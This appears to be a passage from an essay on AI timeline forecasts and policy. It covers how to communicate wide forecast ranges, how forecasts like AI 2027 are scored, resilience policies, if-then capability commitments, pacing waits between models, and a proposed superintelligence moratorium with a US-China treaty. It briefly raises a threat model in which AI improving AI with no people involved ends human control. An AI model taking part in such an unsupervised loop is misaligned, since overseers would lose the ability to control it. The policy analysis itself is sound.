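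Ord expects a worse reaction once 2027 is over. In his essay for Forethought, he says academics may hope people will understand a named year as a median, but most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. The public may then dismiss everyone who worries about AI, including people who never endorsed the date.

He wrote this before METR's report on Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to return to 2027. They calculated that AI was already speeding up progress as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, wrote in Defense One that superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that faster AI research is not evidence about the later step to AI that beats top experts at everything.

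The group has now named the year twice, so an uneventful 2027 could hurt its credibility more than it would have a year ago. If companies or governments deliberately slow AI down, partly because of such warnings, the public could easily mistake an uneventful year for proof that the forecast was wrong.

### Ways of stating a wide range

Ord would rather tell a minister that nobody knows, and that transformative AI could come next year or six presidential terms from now. He thinks much of the apparent disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar forecasts. Those who worry about AI mention the chance that it comes within a few years, while more conservative people say it will probably take 10 or 20, and both can be true.

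The forecaster in the first section could describe her view in several ways.

| Statement | What a listener may miss |
|---|---|
| "Around 2040" | A 10% chance that it comes by the end of 2029 |
| "It could come within three years" | A 90% chance that it doesn't |
| "Nobody knows" | That she can give odds at all |
| "Between 2033 and 2055" | About half her probability falls outside those years |
| "A one in ten chance by the end of 2029 and an even chance by 2040" | A 10% chance that it takes until after 2075 |

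One of Ord's readers told friends that AI might arrive between 2030 and 2040, and they seemed to find the answer uselessly vague. Another reader suggested giving the median and the quartiles on either side, as American universities do for applicants' test scores. For policymakers, Ord proposed saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This is close to the last row of the table, which seems the best short version because it gives a reason to prepare now without guaranteeing that anything will happen soon. "Nobody knows" is honest, but on its own it is risky because the mayor beside the volcano could easily take it as permission to carry on.

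### Can a forecast this broad be wrong?

Some arrival dates would count against an interval of 3 to 100 years, though none would refute it outright. The broad and narrow curves from earlier sections share a median of 2038. The narrow curve gives a 33% chance that AI arrives between 10 and 14 years from now, and the broad curve gives 12%, so arrival in that period would favor the narrow forecast by a factor of 2.6. Arrival within four years would favor the broad forecast by a factor of about 50, because the broad curve gives it a 15% chance and the narrow curve 0.3%. A broad forecast therefore does slightly worse if AI arrives near the middle of the range, but avoids doing much worse if it arrives elsewhere.

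The same method gives a fair measure of how much credibility a forecaster should lose if AI does not beat top experts by the end of 2027. Suppose one forecaster gave even odds that it would and another gave 10%. Someone who had trusted them equally should then give the first a weight of 36% and the second 64%. The first forecaster loses some credibility, but much less than public ridicule would suggest.

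Forecasts about transformative AI can be scored before it arrives. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which would put the leap to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised the figure to 70–90%. It also listed errors in the scenario. China's government had not merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, as it does in the story, and a survey of how much AI was on the public's mind had shown no change. The best argument for writing a specific scenario is that readers can check details like these only if it includes them.

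A forecast that names a year still can't be tested unless it defines the event. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report never defines AGI, so nobody will be able to score the prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a far wider range, but its forecast will be easier to judge because it concerns a precisely defined event.

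### The case for resilience

A wrong forecast damages the forecaster's credibility, and it can harm everyone else if a government acts on it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warned of this risk in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. They later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

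Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations that weigh the probability of an AI catastrophe against the cost of preventing it. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Neither method is available for AI risk, so the estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They also argue that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

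Drastic policies can also increase the danger. If governments allowed only a few organisations to build powerful AI, many products would depend on the same models and share their flaws, just as Windows machines around the world once shared flaws that let computer worms spread. Enforcement would have to become harsher as training became cheaper, and a single leaked model could defeat the scheme.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They sort resilience policies into four groups:

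- protecting institutions such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, for example by hiring technical experts into government and requiring companies to be open about high-stakes systems
- measures that help whatever AI turns out to be like, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
- measures that help if AI is normal but could make a superintelligence harder to control, such as promoting competition and releasing models openly

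They call the first three groups "no regret" policies and hope that people with very different views of AI can support them. They would pursue the fourth cautiously and be ready to change course.

That readiness helps little with open releases, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The fourth group therefore fails Narayanan and Kapoor's own test, that a policy should do no harm if its assumptions are wrong. Their objection to unfounded probabilities also applies here, since a government that encourages open releases is betting that AI will stay normal.

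The appeal to legitimacy can also support restrictions. Ord told Wiblin that people who impose enormous risks on strangers should have to meet ordinary standards of evidence, and that building superintelligence would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it. Narayanan and Kapoor instead ask the state to justify its restrictions. Whether the developers or the state should bear the burden of justification depends largely on how dangerous one thinks the technology is, and Ord disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about that.

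Other critics accept much of the forecast. *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether work will be unrecognisable by 2035, but argues that this doesn't settle whether AI might change human life more than any earlier technology. A review in the legal journal Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic intervention doesn't apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

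Resilience measures also need government funding to work, even when everyone supports them. Narayanan and Kapoor again argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that society can become more resilient without emergency powers, but they acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to invest.

Narayanan has since narrowed the claim. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan 2026), he said the normal-technology view holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement. In September, commenting on Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI now does, he said the data didn't suggest an intelligence explosion was close. He expected people to remain a bottleneck, because much of their work lies between the tasks anyone can specify, and he thought this was good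 for safety. But he said a fully closed loop, with AI improving AI and no people involved, could end human control. He called such a loop a more important and more practical target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses.

### Five proposals compared

The table compares the main proposals by how long they take, whether governments can undo them, how much they help if transformative AI comes early, and what downsides they have if it comes late. The entries are rough judgements.

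| Measure | Lead time | Reversible? | Benefit if AI arrives by 2030 | Cost if it arrives after 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing and incident reporting | Months if voluntary, years if by law | Easily | Earlier warning | Staff and paperwork |
| Commitments triggered by a measured capability | Months to write, longer to prepare the safeguards | Easily | High if tests detect the capability in time | Very little until the trigger |
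| Tools for pacing AI | Probably years | Yes, since nobody has to use them | Low unless the work goes quickly | Research money |
| Evaluators inside companies and a wait between models | A year or more | Yes, by repeal | High if rivals also wait | Repeated delays to useful models |
| Moratorium on superintelligence, with a US-China deal | Probably many years | With difficulty, by design | Very high, but only if it is ready | Small if the ban is narrow, large if it is broad |

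### Testing, reporting and triggers

Outside testing and incident reporting are the easiest measures to defend, and both Ord and his critics could support them, but they still have to be well designed. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report some serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds important gaps. It cites three recent cases, involving the AI platform Hugging Face, the software library RubyGems and an Australian government health portal, and warns that similar incidents could go unreported unless regulators interpret the rules with their purpose in mind.

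Commitments triggered by a capability don't depend on a date. A company or government decides in advance that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, specified safeguards must be in place before anyone uses it, and development will stop if they aren't. Karnofsky called these "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Sceptics can agree to them because they require little if the capability never appears.

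It is hard to know when a model has developed a dangerous capability. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons, though it hadn't confirmed this. This was the cautious choice, but a company under more commercial pressure could use the same doubt to justify continuing without stricter safeguards.

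Safeguards also take time to build. Suppose a company sets a trigger based on METR's time horizon, which doubles about every 3.6 months. If it sets the trigger at an eighth of the dangerous level, it gets about 11 months of warning. To get two years, it would have to set the trigger at about a hundredth of that level, when many people would find the danger hard to believe. People can use a trigger to decide when to use a safeguard, but if the safeguard takes years to build, they have to start building it before the trigger is reached.

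### Pacing the frontier

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government. They asked it to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Without such tools, the government might be unable to slow development safely even if it wanted to. If AI turns out to progress slowly, the government will have spent some money on research it didn't need.

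In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Dario Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The wait applies close to the point where AI begins to build its successors, which Narayanan considers the best target for regulation. Five such waits would add up to 10 to 15 months. On the broad curve, delaying every arrival date by a year would reduce a five-year project's chance of finishing too late from 21% to 15%. The waits would therefore help other preparation as well as give evaluators time to examine each model.

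However, foreign competitors may not wait. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated that the best Chinese models were about four months behind the best American ones on a composite benchmark, though they thought the true gap might be larger. Two 90-day waits could erase that lead if Chinese developers kept working and American research stopped. American companies would lose less than that because they could continue their research with older models during the wait, but an American law would still work much better with an international agreement to support it.

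David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means that an industry shapes the rules in its own favour, for instance by supporting requirements that only large companies can afford. The charge is plausible for risk assessments, since a small company may struggle to pay for them. It is weaker for the wait, which would mainly affect companies with the strongest models, including Amodei's. A law could reduce the risk of capture by exempting smaller developers and letting the government, rather than the companies, choose the evaluators.

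Others think Amodei's plan is too mild. If a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, Lifland and colleagues want development to pause or slow substantially, ideally across the whole industry and then by international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

### A moratorium and a treaty

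Ord wants a moratorium on superintelligence. He prefers "moratorium" to "pause" because development resumes automatically after a pause, whereas a moratorium lasts until somebody makes a convincing case for lifting it. He hasn't decided exactly what it should restrict. A government could limit what AI systems can do, how much they improve in a year, or how much computing power companies may use to automate AI research.

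The benefits lost to a moratorium depend on what it restricts. A ban on superintelligence alone would sacrifice almost nothing until someone could build it, so little would be lost if AI came late. A limit on yearly improvement would hold back useful systems at once. It would be the worse mistake if the danger were decades away, but it would be easier to enforce because nobody would have to judge whether a system was close to superintelligence.

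Ord also thinks the United States and China could agree not to build superintelligence, once existing systems make the danger visible to their leaders. He says that few of the many people who consider such a deal impossible to verify have spent even a day on the problem. During the Cold War, negotiators arranged for bombers to be sawn in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see the pieces. For AI, he suggests chips that report their location, physical inspections, and the destruction of equal amounts of computing power on both sides.

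This is a good argument for studying verification now, since the bomber solution came only after long thought, but it doesn't show that a deal could be ready by 2030. If progress is as fast as Lifland and colleagues expect, leaders may have only months between seeing the danger and losing the chance to stop, so the work that the employees' letter requests would have to be done before they see the danger.

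A moratorium could backfire too. Ord recognises that chips could pile up while it lasts, and many developers could end up just below the limit, ready to race when it ends. He thinks governments could respond by restricting the few companies that make chipmaking equipment. The moratorium might also become easier to maintain with time, as investors lost interest and researchers came to see the work as wrong. He compares this to human cloning, which most scientists don't want to do.

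*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, works through a similar policy. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project again had to explain the year in its title, this time by saying that the scenario was a recommendation and not a prediction.

### What governments have done

Governments have mostly chosen measures from the top of the table. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some models before their release. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at preventing catastrophic harm from advanced models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes Newsom's demand for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". A year later Newsom signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

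The EU has gone furthest with binding rules, but its duties for high-risk AI systems will take effect about seven years after the AI Act was proposed. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021. An amendment in July 2026 postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. On the broad curve, transformative AI has a 31% chance of arriving within seven years. China's economic planning agency said in November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the news site ifeng.

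The AI Futures Project says Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. But Sacks's reaction suggests that Amodei's plan faces opposition inside the administration, and Ord's moratorium is even further from being adopted.

### Should good measures depend on the date?

The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI, thinks people spend far too much time on timelines. In her view, the risk has been too high and too close for at least two years, so people should now work to reduce it. If every new forecast changes what someone should do, their plan was probably too fragile. She has seen people abandon projects that would do the most good in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones that turn out to be worse. They forget that a project can be useful before its peak, and that AI may arrive later than their median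 forecast.

She is right about that mistake and that some measures deserve support under any plausible timeline. *Radical Optionality* makes a similar case for building governments' capacity to oversee AI. It assumes a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, but its argument doesn't depend on the exact year. A government that hires people who can evaluate models will have a use for them whether transformative AI arrives in 2029 or 2049.

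The case for a pause depends more on the date. If a pause begins in 2027 and dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived in 2030, it gives up three years of useful progress before it prevents any harm. If the danger would have come in 2057, it gives up thirty years of progress for what may be the same benefit. People who expect AI late therefore have good reason to prefer a pause that starts only when specified conditions are met. A supporter of an immediate pause could reply that today's systems are already dangerous enough to justify stopping, but that argument needs evidence about those systems.

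The expected date also affects which good measure should come first. Outside testing and research on treaty verification are both worthwhile on any timeline, but a small team that expects transformative AI in 2028 should probably work on testing, while one that expects it in 2040 could do more good with verification. One of her critics adds that careful forecasts have persuaded people in government to take AI seriously when they had many other problems to deal with. She finds that forecasts tend to frighten newcomers and start arguments about the numbers.

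It helps to leave forecasts out of the argument for measures that don't need them. A campaigner for incident reporting can point to incidents that companies failed to report, and will have nothing to retract if a forecast for 2027 proves wrong. Someone who wants a 90-day wait or a moratorium has to say how soon the danger might come, because the downsides of those measures depend on it.
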